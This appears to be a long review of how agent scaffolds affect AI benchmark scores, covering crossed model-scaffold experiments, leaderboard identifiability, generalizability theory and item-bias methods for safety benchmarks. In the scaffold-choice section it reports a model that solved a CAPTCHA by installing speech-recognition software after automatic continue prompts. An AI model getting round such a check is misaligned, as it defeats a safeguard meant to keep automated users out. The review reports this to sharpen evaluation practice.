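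The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them avoids the problem. On Level 2, Haiku scored 26 points lower when it planned first and then executed (20 if failed attempts count as wrong), whereas Gemini scored 11 points higher. Both 95% intervals exclude zero. This is much better evidence of an interaction between model and scaffold than a single task in τ-bench.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On Level 1, with failed attempts excluded, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, and Starace rejected the prediction. But the rejection depends heavily on ReAct, which had different tools. Between the two planning scaffolds, the Level 2 gap was 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as predicted. The pattern doesn't hold across companies, because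 Gemini's gap of 11 points is larger than Sonnet's even though Gemini is the stronger model on these questions. The prediction may hold within the Claude family for scaffolds with the same tools, but the experiment doesn't support it as a general rule.

### Similar pass rates at different costs

Changing the scaffold can have almost no effect on one outcome and a large effect on another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They counted tokens, the fragments of text that companies use to bill for model use, and divided the total by the number of tasks solved.

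| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For either model, pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, while token use differs by a factor of about 40. The 8-point figure is approximate because the paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer solved tasks in four of the six cells. These small differences don't prove that the scaffolds are equally good, because the interval for the largest one runs from 0 to 18 points. Showing that two pass rates are practically the same requires an equivalence test with a margin set in advance.

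The factor of 40 is also uncertain because, as Vats and Golev acknowledge, differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may contribute to it. Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which seems too few for a loop that sends the model its instructions and history on every turn. If Goose's count leaves out repeated context, the true ratio could be far smaller.

Other measures also differed between scaffolds. OpenCode averaged about two turns per task in which the agent neither edited a file nor issued a new command, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 for Goose. In OpenHands, six to eight of the 50 runs per model ended with the agent accepting a plausible but wrong solution, which never happened in the other two scaffolds.

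*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence on cost because it prices every configuration at the same rates. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks at $4.66 per task in a minimal scaffold called PI, and 52% at $19.94 per task in DeepSeek's scaffold.

Scaffolds can also affect some aspects of success more than others. On medical calculation and retrieval from patient records, Wang and colleagues measured how often agents gave a usable answer, and how good the answers were on questions that the model answered in every scaffold. The rate of usable answers differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds, while answer quality differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. A low score in one of those scaffolds may therefore mean that the agent ran out of time before answering, in which case the score reveals little about the agent's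 medical skill.

### All 32 combinations of five components

Comparing whole scaffolds doesn't show which component makes the difference. The usual next step is to add or remove one component at a time, as Yang and colleagues did with SWE-agent. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) instead tests all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning (a fixed format for each step) and reflection (a self-check after each observation).

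The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. The score measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. These are four of the 32 results.

| | Without structured reasoning | With structured reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.217 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.271 |

Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 when added alone, and reflection lowered it by 0.072. If these effects simply added up, using both would have brought the score down to 0.145, but it was 0.271. Detecting this interaction requires testing the two components together.

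A component's measured effect also depends on which other components are already present. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score by 0.067, but removing it from the full set of five lowered the score by 0.068, from 0.210 to 0.142. Two correctly run experiments could therefore disagree about whether structured reasoning helps. The full factorial compares scores with and without each component for all 16 combinations of the other four. Structured reasoning's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the five components could be added, is +0.028.

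When the experiment was repeated over ten random seeds, the surplus from combining structured reasoning and reflection fell from 0.126 to 0.045. Structured reasoning still lowered the average score by 0.018 when added to tools alone and raised it by 0.027 when reflection was already present, but these effects are small.

Liu also found that the sum of the five separate effects explains 92% of the variation among the 32 scores, and that adding interactions between pairs of components makes predictions worse. This is weaker evidence against interference than it seems, because the presence of tools explains 86% by itself, partly because the tool instructions also tell the agent how to submit an answer. Of the remaining 14%, the other four components' separate effects explain about 5 points, leaving 8 to interactions and noise. For someone who has already decided to use tools, interactions could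 matter as much as the other four components' separate effects.

Some of the paper's stronger claims have less support. In its table for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding reflection to tools raises the score to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the best result. This contradicts Liu's claim that adding components to tools one at a time gets stuck at 22%. Liu also stresses that some smaller combination matched or beat the full set in every setting, but with up to 31 smaller combinations, at least one is likely to do so by chance. The effects may also matter less for stronger models, since the tested combinations scored almost the same with Claude Haiku 4.5.

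### An identical scaffold or the best one for each model

To compare two models fairly, a tester can run both in the same scaffold or run each in the scaffold that suits it best. Li and colleagues ran five recent models in four scaffolds, and also ran Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. Their results on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 show that this choice matters.

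| Rule for choosing the scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands for both | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 points |
| PI for both | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 points |
| Average of the four shared scaffolds | 40.9% | 54.0% | −13.1 points |
| Each developer's own scaffold | 49.2% | 55.6% | −6.3 points |
| Best scaffold for each | 57.1% | 60.3% | −3.2 points |

Each figure comes from one counted run per task. Even if the results in different cells were independent, the 38-point change in Claude's lead between OpenHands and PI would have a standard error of about 12 points, so the interaction between model and scaffold is probably real. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks and could be luck. Opus 5's scores also span 27 points across scaffolds, which is more evidence that strong models can depend heavily on the scaffold.

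Judging from the logs, some of these interactions seem to come from how time limits on commands are set. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, once made the same mistake in two scaffolds, starting an image editor with a command that never finished. PI puts no time limit on commands by default, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and failed. The other scaffold, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned an error, and the model then found the cause and completed the task. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may be one reason such a bare scaffold suits it.

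Using an identical scaffold shows what will happen if a company keeps its agent software and replaces the model, but the result holds only for that software. An identical scaffold is also not necessarily neutral, since it may do the work that the test is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues audited their own data-collection benchmark, in which the original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. On one task, seven models produced byte-identical submissions. When the researchers left these jobs to the models, accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.

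Giving each model its best scaffold is more useful to a buyer who can choose the whole system, or to a safety evaluator who wants to know what a model could do when used skillfully. But it is difficult to put equal effort into finding the best scaffold for every model. According to Starace, the evaluation group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its study of long software tasks, and less on the others. When tuning is this uneven, differences in scores partly reflect how much time engineers spent on each model.

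The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high. If four scaffolds were equally good for a model, the highest of four independent scores on 63 tasks would on average be about 6 points too high. A tester can avoid this by choosing each model's scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. The same problem affects Li and colleagues' finding that Codex was never GPT-6 Astra's best scaffold, because they compared Codex with the highest-scoring of four other scaffolds. Codex trailed by 2 to 5 points, a gap small enough that this bias could explain it. Most public leaderboards can't support either comparison directly, since they lack scores for many pairs of models and scaffolds.

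Which scaffold is best also depends on what the tester scores. In one office task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep out automated users. In PI and in DeepSeek's scaffold, it asked the user to complete the check and failed the task. In openJiuwen it also asked, but the scaffold automatically sent a message to continue working. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the check, passed it and received full marks. This happened in only one of 120 tasks, but a tester who chose the scaffold by score would favor the one in which the model got around the check.

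## Separating model from scaffold on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards hold whatever people chose to run and could afford, so most of the possible combinations of model and scaffold are missing.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more systematic public leaderboards, known as HAL. Its shared software runs agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, logs every model call and adds up the cost. The first release covered nine models in 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. Most benchmarks came with a specialist scaffold, and on three of them the researchers also ran their own general-purpose scaffold. The specialist scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 bug fixes.

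Even careful researchers can misattribute differences between agents when a leaderboard doesn't test every model with every scaffold. To show how much scaffolds affect cost, Kapoor and colleagues compare GPT-5 in the web scaffold SeeAct, at $171, with Claude Sonnet 4 in another, Browser-Use, at $1,577. The two were within two points of each other in accuracy. But the model changed along with the scaffold, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to either alone.

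Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more useful. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, by Zhang and colleagues, collects several. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from the vendor Morph's leaderboard, and the others come from HAL.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL, a standard scaffold) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 points |
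| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (HAL generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) | 34 points |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (HAL generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) | 34 points |

The top six models on SWE-bench Pro scored within 4.9 points of one another in the SEAL scaffold, so a 9.5-point gain would move the sixth well above the first.

Model comparisons can be reliable despite scaffold gaps this large. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored 34 points lower in the generalist scaffold than in SWE-agent, so Sonnet led by 22 points in both. For these two models, the scaffold has a large main effect and no interaction with the model. Comparing scores from different scaffolds can mislead, since GPT-5 in SWE-agent (46%) beats Sonnet in the generalist scaffold (34%).

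### When the data can identify a scaffold's effect

Suppose a model and a scaffold have only been tested with each other, and together they score 20 points above a benchmark's average. The model may contribute 20 points and the scaffold none, or the scaffold may contribute 25 and the model −5. Every split that adds up to 20 fits the score equally well, so repeating the test would not show which one is right.

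If a scaffold has run with only one model, but that model has also run in a scaffold that other models share, the runs in the shared scaffold provide an estimate of the model's own effect. The rest of the model's score in the first scaffold is then attributed to that scaffold. But this remainder comes from a single pairing, so it also includes any special fit between the model and the scaffold, and the data can't separate that fit from the scaffold's own effect.

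*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed HAL after it had grown to 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. HAL contained 209 of the 702 possible pairs of model and scaffold, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds had run on only one benchmark.

A small number of shared scaffolds and models link the benchmarks. For example, SeeAct has run only on Online Mind2Web, a test on live websites, where the generalist scaffold has never run. An analyst has to compare them through Browser-Use, which shares Online Mind2Web with SeeAct and AssistantBench with the generalist. Adding the difference between SeeAct and Browser-Use on the first benchmark to the difference between Browser-Use and the generalist on the second gives an estimate for SeeAct against the generalist, provided that Browser-Use is equally good on both benchmarks.

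AssistantBench links Online Mind2Web and its two scaffolds to the rest of the data. Without that link, an analyst could add any number to the Online Mind2Web effect and subtract it from the effects of both scaffolds without changing any prediction. Hardy and colleagues found that their overall results stayed stable when they removed the link. This is only limited reassurance, because their method assumes that all scaffold effects come from one common distribution, which yields an estimate even when the data cannot determine one.

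### Claude Code's low ability estimate

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, combined the public results of four coding benchmarks by extending item response theory. Ordinary IRT would give each agent one ability. They give the model and the scaffold separate abilities and add them:

P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded passes and failures. Because the formula gives a model the same ability under every scaffold, it can predict results for model-scaffold pairs that nobody has run.

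Ge and colleagues' method accurately predicts which tasks unseen pairs of familiar models and scaffolds will solve, with an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The AUC is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. A baseline that used only how often agents solved each task reached 0.852 and 0.839. Ge and colleagues conclude that model and scaffold abilities can be added together without interaction terms.

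The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the AUC suggests. As the baseline shows, much of the AUC comes from knowing which tasks are hard, and a scaffold that reverses the order of two close models would barely change it. The average model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had run in only three scaffolds, which gives few chances to detect an interaction between model and scaffold.

The scaffold abilities need even more care, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds occur only once in the data. Ge and colleagues noticed that scaffolds seen once with a capable model tend to have high abilities, and they warn that many of these values are poorly calibrated.

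Claude Code appears more often, but it ranked 65th of 72, with an estimated ability of −0.713. If the formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% chance of solving a task in Claude Code, it gives the same model a 56% chance in Terminus 2, a plain scaffold from the makers of Terminal-Bench. The estimate reflects the Terminal-Bench 2.0 data, where Opus 4.5 scored higher in Terminus 2 and at least three other scaffolds than in Claude Code.

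But Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the only one of the four benchmarks with results for Claude Code, so −0.713 combines the scaffold's general quality with how well it suits that benchmark. Results on other benchmarks are more favourable. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, and *Just a Wrapper?*, a reanalysis of HAL by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, found that Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard. The number is a fair summary of Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the models tested there, but not a ranking of Claude Code in general.

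### Two estimates of how much the scaffold matters

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, avoided most of these gaps by running the tests themselves, at a cost of more than $300,000. They converted 54 benchmarks to one format and ran eight models three times on 6,627 tasks. Each model ran in Terminus 2 and in its own developer's scaffold, which was Codex for GPT models, Claude Code for Claude models and Gemini CLI for Gemini models. (Harbor-Index is the set of 82 hard tasks that they later selected from this pool. The result below comes from the full pool.)

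Shi and colleagues' regression gives every benchmark its own baseline, because differences between benchmarks account for about 75% of the variation in scores. It also estimates one coefficient for each model and one for each scaffold. The model coefficients spanned a range of 0.451, which is 5.2 times the scaffold coefficients' range of 0.087. They conclude that scaffold design can't substitute for a capable model.

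Every model ran in Terminus 2, so it links all the models and scaffolds in the regression. But Codex was never run with Claude models, nor Claude Code with GPT models. The coefficient for Codex is therefore its average advantage over Terminus 2 for three GPT models, which would include any benefit from OpenAI building both the scaffold and the models. The regression has no interaction term to account for that benefit.

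Wang and colleagues had a complete grid for their medical tasks, so they could apply the previous section's arithmetic to each pairing's average score for each random seed. Their "harness share" is 24% of the variation, the sum of the scaffold's own part (12%) and the interaction (12%).

The harness share includes the interaction between model and scaffold, which belongs as much to the model as to the scaffold. Adding the interaction to the model's 58% instead would give a "model share" of 70%. The harness share also varies by task. It reached 40% when agents had to find facts in long patient histories. In clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between seeds made up 40% of the variation, slightly more than the model's 36%.

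Wang and colleagues also divided the average variance from swapping scaffolds by the average variance from swapping models. On the patient histories, this ratio was 0.64 with all five models, so the choice of model mattered more, but it was 1.45 with only the three models in their main table, which made the scaffold matter more.

### Why the ratios disagree

*How good is your harness?* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best scaffold improves results about as much as choosing the best model. This seems to contradict the 5.2 reported by Shi and colleagues, but both can be right, as Zhang and colleagues' results show. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and these are the percentages solved:

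| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Average | 58.2 | 59.0 | 57.2 | 58.1 |

The researchers chose these three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard. We can add a hypothetical fourth model that scores 30 points below the average of the other three in every scaffold. The next table shows the scaffold's effect divided by the model's, so a number above 1 means that the scaffold has the larger effect.

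| What is compared | Three matched models | With the weaker model added |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the averages (best minus worst) | 5.5 | 0.32 |
| Gain from picking the best over the average | 5.7 | 0.60 |
| Variance of the averages | 30 | 0.10 |
| Variance with the interaction counted on both sides | 7.8 | 0.11 |

Reading across shows that adding one model changes the conclusion from "the scaffold matters far more" to "the model matters far more", although the scaffolds are the same. Reading down shows that the same nine scores give ratios from 5.5 to 30, depending on how the effects are measured. Using variances exaggerates the larger effect because it squares the differences, while counting the interaction on both sides moves the ratio towards 1. The result also depends on which scaffolds are included. Without the minimal one, the range of the scaffold averages would fall from 10 points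 to about 5.

Zhang and colleagues say they don't consider their ratio of 7.8 universal. It is also unreliable for their own grid. If their runs were about as noisy as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, three identical models would show a variance of around 3.4 within each scaffold. The measured variance was only 2.4, so the ratio's denominator could be entirely noise. The grid is decent evidence that the fuller scaffold helps all three models, but it can't show how many times more the scaffold matters than the model.

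Shi and colleagues tested models from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, a range more like that in the column with the weaker model. Their four scaffolds were all established products or reference designs. The study also averaged over 54 benchmarks, so a scaffold that helps on some and hurts on others ends up with a coefficient near zero. Some of those benchmarks, such as GPQA-Diamond, began as plain question sets, where a scaffold probably has less to do than on a command line. Terminal-Bench 2.0, by contrast, is a single benchmark whose leaderboard accepts third-party scaffolds.

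The two analyses also use different measures. A range runs from the weakest model to the best, while the gain from picking the best model depends much less on the weakest, at least if it is measured from the average. A range also tends to grow with the number of things compared, and Shi and colleagues compared eight models but only four scaffolds. If both sets of effects were normally distributed, their ratio of 5.2 between ranges would correspond to a ratio of about 3.7 between standard deviations and about 14 between variances.

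Ge and colleagues' estimates show the same dependence within one dataset. Across all their models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, abilities span 8.7 units, about twice the 4.4 units for scaffolds. Among the top 15 models, abilities span only 2.0 units, less than half the range for scaffolds.

Results from HAL don't settle whether models or scaffolds affect scores more. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. But they first adjusted for the cost of each run, and since better models often cost more, the adjustment may have removed some of the variation due to models. Hardy and colleagues estimated nearly equal standard deviations, 0.78 for models and 0.79 for scaffolds. The 95% interval for scaffolds ran from 0.06 to 1.74, so scaffolds may have almost no effect or about twice the effect of models.

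For a company choosing among the few strongest models, the choice of scaffold can therefore easily matter more than the choice of model, but the model matters much more in a comparison of this year's models with those from three years ago.

### Why more tasks don't replace more scaffolds

The usual remedy for an uncertain ranking is a longer test. Hardy and colleagues worked out how much that would help on HAL, using 29,923 runs on 1,117 tasks. They modelled each pass or failure on the same logistic scale as Ge and colleagues, but with a separate variance for each source of variation, including interactions. Because the model is hierarchical, its estimates for combinations with little data also draw on data from the others.

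The coefficient G, calculated from these variances, estimates how well a ranking would hold up under other conditions of the same kind. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold, G was between 0.935 and 0.994 on all nine benchmarks. For models alone, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Scores that rank complete agents very reliably can therefore be a poor basis for ranking the models inside them.

For a test with b benchmarks, s scaffolds and t tasks per benchmark, the formula for ranking models across benchmarks is

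G = M / (M + BM/b + MS/s + BMS/(bs) + TM/(bt) + R/(bts))

M is the variance between models. BM, MS and BMS are the variances from a model's interactions with the benchmark, with the scaffold, and with both together. TM is the variance from its interaction with the task, and R is the residual variance. There is no term for a scaffold effect that helps every model equally, because it doesn't change the ranking.

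The number of tasks, t, divides only the last two terms. A model that happens to suit the only scaffold in a test has the same advantage on every task, so averaging over more tasks doesn't remove it. Removing it requires testing with other scaffolds.

Squaring the standard deviations that Hardy and colleagues report gives variances of 0.61 for M, 0.27 for BM, 0.13 for MS, 0.30 for BMS, 0.77 for TM and 3.29 for R. The calculations below use these values, and every design except the last has 300 runs per model.

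| Design | G |
|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 1 scaffold, 300 tasks | 0.46 |
| 1 benchmark, 3 scaffolds, 100 tasks | 0.58 |
| 3 benchmarks, 1 scaffold, 100 tasks each | 0.65 |
| 3 benchmarks, 3 scaffolds, about 33 tasks each | 0.77 |
| 1 benchmark, 1 scaffold, unlimited tasks | 0.46 |

Going from 300 tasks to infinitely many adds less than 0.01, while spreading the original 300 runs over three benchmarks and three scaffolds adds 0.3. These figures are rough because HAL has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark and the variances that involve scaffolds are uncertain.

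Hardy and colleagues project that adding unlimited tasks to any single one of the nine benchmarks would raise its G by at most 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, G would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. They also estimate that using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would bring G to 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

Hardy and colleagues tested whether the separated model effects predict performance outside HAL by comparing them with results on four other benchmarks, removing the matching HAL benchmark where there was overlap. The average rank correlation was 0.79, against 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores. The correlation improved on all four benchmarks, but each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, so none was conclusive on its own.

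Two details in the data are reasons for caution. The list of scaffolds includes the few-shot agent for τ-bench's airline tasks, which Kapoor and colleagues had excluded because its worked examples came from the benchmark. The studies also seem to conflict over CORE-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues estimate that two randomly chosen scaffolds would rank models there very similarly (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's specialist scaffold, were not the best in Claude Code. The likely reason is again the choice of models. Claude Code ran there with Claude models, and small changes can reorder a few similar models, whereas most scaffolds will agree on the order of a wide range of models.

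### Disclosure as a condition of comparison

Zhang and colleagues argue that agent scores are not valid for comparing models unless the scaffold is disclosed. They propose that every submission include a "Harness Card" listing the runtime, budgets, tools, context handling, retry rules, logs, output checks, and permissions. Model comparisons would then have to either use one specified scaffold for all models or vary the scaffold as a factor and report the variances. The smallest acceptable experiment would have two models and two scaffolds.

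One objection is that better models will manage their own context and recover from their own errors, so the problem will disappear. Zhang and colleagues reply that scaffolds have grown more elaborate as models have improved, and that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code without removing them. This shows that developers still find scaffolds worth building, but not that the differences between good scaffolds are as large as they were.

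Others would standardize the scaffold instead of asking vendors to fill in a detailed card. Zhang and colleagues accept a single shared scaffold as one valid method, but point out that any such scaffold will suit some models better than others. Vendors also compete on their scaffolds, so they have little reason to give them up. That competition may also make them reluctant to fill in the card.

A more technical objection is that interactions between model and scaffold are too small to matter, so any shared scaffold would rank models correctly. Zhang and colleagues' reply is weak. They cite WarpGrep, a search tool that changed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but they also report that it added 2.1 to 2.2 points to every model. Gains that similar are almost a pure main effect, and they can reverse the order of two models only if the models were nearly tied or if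 just one of them has the tool. The six reversals in Zhang and colleagues' own grid may be noise. The crossed experiments of Starace and of Li and colleagues are much better evidence that interactions can be large.

For a buyer who will use Claude Code with a Claude model exactly as sold, the score of the pair is the right one. Separating the model from the scaffold matters to anyone who plans to run the model in different software, or who reads the score as a fact about the model.

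A disclosure card can show readers that two scores came from different scaffolds, but not how many points the difference in scaffolds accounts for. A company can still try ten scaffolds and submit the best. The model may also change without notice. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights behind a model's name.

Running every model in one common scaffold would help more. Terminal-Bench 2.0 already does this with Terminus 2, while other teams submit whatever scaffolds they like. The common scaffold lets all the models be compared, and each further submission then adds information about the scaffold it uses. Ge and colleagues checked their method with these runs and found that model abilities estimated from Terminus 2 alone correlated at 0.974 with those estimated from the full data. If each new scaffold also had to run with two or three models already used in other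 scaffolds, the estimate of its effect would no longer depend on a single model-scaffold pairing.

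## Testing whether benchmark items treat two developers' models alike

Running every model in one scaffold makes scores easier to compare, but each score is a count of passes over many tasks or prompts, which psychometricians call items. Adding up passes makes sense only if each item measures the same thing in every model. Suppose two companies' models are equally inclined to refuse harmful requests, but one company's models have memorized more song lyrics, and a quarter of the test asks for copyrighted lyrics. That company's models will fail more items, and a reader may conclude that they are less cautious. Most of the methods below come from educational testing, where the same problem arises in comparing groups of students.

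### Levels of invariance

Sühr and colleagues write Meredith's definition of measurement invariance as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X denotes the answers, ξ the trait, y a particular level of the trait, g the group, and F the distribution of the answers. The equation allows the groups to differ in the trait itself.

Researchers usually test this by fitting a simpler model in each group and comparing the parameters. For item i the model is

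Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The intercept α is the expected answer when the trait is at zero, the loading λ is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit, and ε is noise. The three usual levels of invariance each add a requirement to the level above them in the table.

| Level | What has to be the same in both groups | What a tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | Whether the groups' answers have the same overall structure |
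| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences between members of the same group, and how the trait relates to other measures |
| Scalar (or strong) | The intercepts as well | The groups' average trait levels |

For example, suppose a grader scores refusals from 0 to 10, and the loading is 2 for both companies' models. The intercept is 3 for company A and 4 for company B, because B's models add a stock warning that earns a point whatever the request. At a trait level of 2, a model from A scores 7 and a model from B scores 8. Metric invariance holds because the loadings are equal, so a two-point gap between two of A's models reflects the same trait difference as a two-point gap between two of B's. Scalar invariance fails because the intercepts differ, so comparing the companies' average scores would overstate the caution of B's models by one point relative to A's. Claims that one developer's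 models are more cautious or more violent than another's compare averages, so they need scalar invariance.

Similar average scores can make a comparison look sound even without measurement invariance. On human personality tests scored from 1 to 5, human averages are near the middle (2.89 to 3.66 in one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite). A model that gives the same answer to every question can also score near the middle, because the tests include reversed questions, where agreeing lowers the score. Some studies concluded from such similar averages that models have human-like personalities. Sühr and colleagues found that the factor loadings differed between people and models, so even metric invariance failed.

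Invariance is necessary for a fair comparison, but it doesn't guarantee that the test measures behavior. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing too readily. The answers formed five consistent traits, but the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior.

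### Differential item functioning

DIF analysis looks for failures of invariance one item at a time. For items that a test-taker either passes or fails, the two-parameter IRT model is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the test-taker's trait level (often called ability, even when the trait is something like refusal), b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and σ is the logistic function. Since a(θ − b) equals aθ − ab, the discrimination plays the part of the loading and −ab plays the part of the intercept.

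An item has DIF if a or b differs between groups. If only b differs, the DIF is uniform, meaning that one group has the advantage at every trait level. If a differs, the DIF is non-uniform, meaning that the advantage changes with the trait level and can reverse. For example, a scaffold that makes the model write a plan first might cause non-uniform DIF by helping weak models with a task and hindering strong ones.

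In the Mantel–Haenszel method, the tester matches the groups by sorting everyone into bands by total score or another estimate of ability, then compares the groups' odds of passing (passes divided by failures) within each band. The common odds ratio combines the bands:

α = Σ(A passes × B failures / N) ÷ Σ(A failures × B passes / N)

N is the number of test-takers in the band. A ratio of 1 means no DIF, and a ratio above 1 means the item favors group A. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the ratio to a "delta" by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. Testers commonly call a delta with an absolute value below 1 negligible, 1 to 1.5 moderate, and 1.5 or more large, according to *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026).

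### An invented example with two scaffolds

Suppose a tester wants to know whether one coding task favors scaffold A over scaffold B. In this invented example, the tester sorts runs into three bands by how well each run's configuration did on the rest of the benchmark, with 20 runs per scaffold in each band.

| Ability band | Passes in A | Passes in B | A passes × B failures | A failures × B passes | Odds ratio |
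|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 2 | 4 × 18 = 72 | 16 × 2 = 32 | 2.25 |
| Middle | 12 | 7 | 12 × 13 = 156 | 8 × 7 = 56 | 2.79 |
| High | 18 | 15 | 18 × 5 = 90 | 2 × 15 = 30 | 3.00 |
| All bands | 34 | 24 | 318 | 118 | 2.69 |

Every band has 40 runs, so N cancels and the common odds ratio is 318/118, or about 2.7. On the ETS scale this is about −2.3, well into the "large" category. If a run in scaffold A had a 50% chance of passing, a run of equal ability in scaffold B would have a 27% chance.

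The evidence is weaker than the label suggests. The Mantel–Haenszel test gives a chi-squared value of 3.79, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.1 to 6.7, which on the delta scale covers everything from negligible to enormous. (The interval barely excludes 1 because it leaves out a small correction that the test includes.)

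If more runs confirmed the ratio, the tester could conclude that this task favors scaffold A more than the other tasks do, but not that A is the better scaffold. Runs in the same band did equally well on the rest of the benchmark, so matching them removed any general advantage. If the tester had compared each model with itself in the two scaffolds, the odds ratio would have included that advantage.

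The ratio also doesn't show what caused the difference. For instance, scaffold B might show only 100 lines of a file at a time when the bug spans 300. Whether that makes the task unfair depends on the purpose of the test, because the limit gets in the way of comparing models but is useful to know about when choosing a scaffold.

The Mantel–Haenszel method can miss non-uniform DIF entirely. Suppose the passes in the three bands had been 8, 10 and 12 in scaffold A and 4, 10 and 16 in scaffold B. Scaffold A would have doubled the passes in the low band and cost a quarter of them in the high band, yet the common odds ratio would be exactly 1. Logistic regression avoids this problem:

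ln(odds of passing) = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If β₃ is zero, β₂ measures uniform DIF, and multiplying it by 2.35 puts it on the ETS scale. If β₃ isn't zero, the DIF is non-uniform. The regression also uses each test-taker's ability directly instead of sorting people or models into bands.

Labels such as "large" depend on the measure and on whose cutoffs the tester adopts. One measure for logistic regression is how much the group terms improve the regression's fit. Cichrová and colleagues list two sets of cutoffs for this measure, and an improvement of 0.10 is negligible under one and large under the other.

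### The HarmBench audit

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied these methods to a safety benchmark, grouping models by developer. They began with HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five datasets into one score per model. Four of the datasets test whether models refuse harmful requests, but three of those had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, which leaves little to analyze. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still separated the models well.

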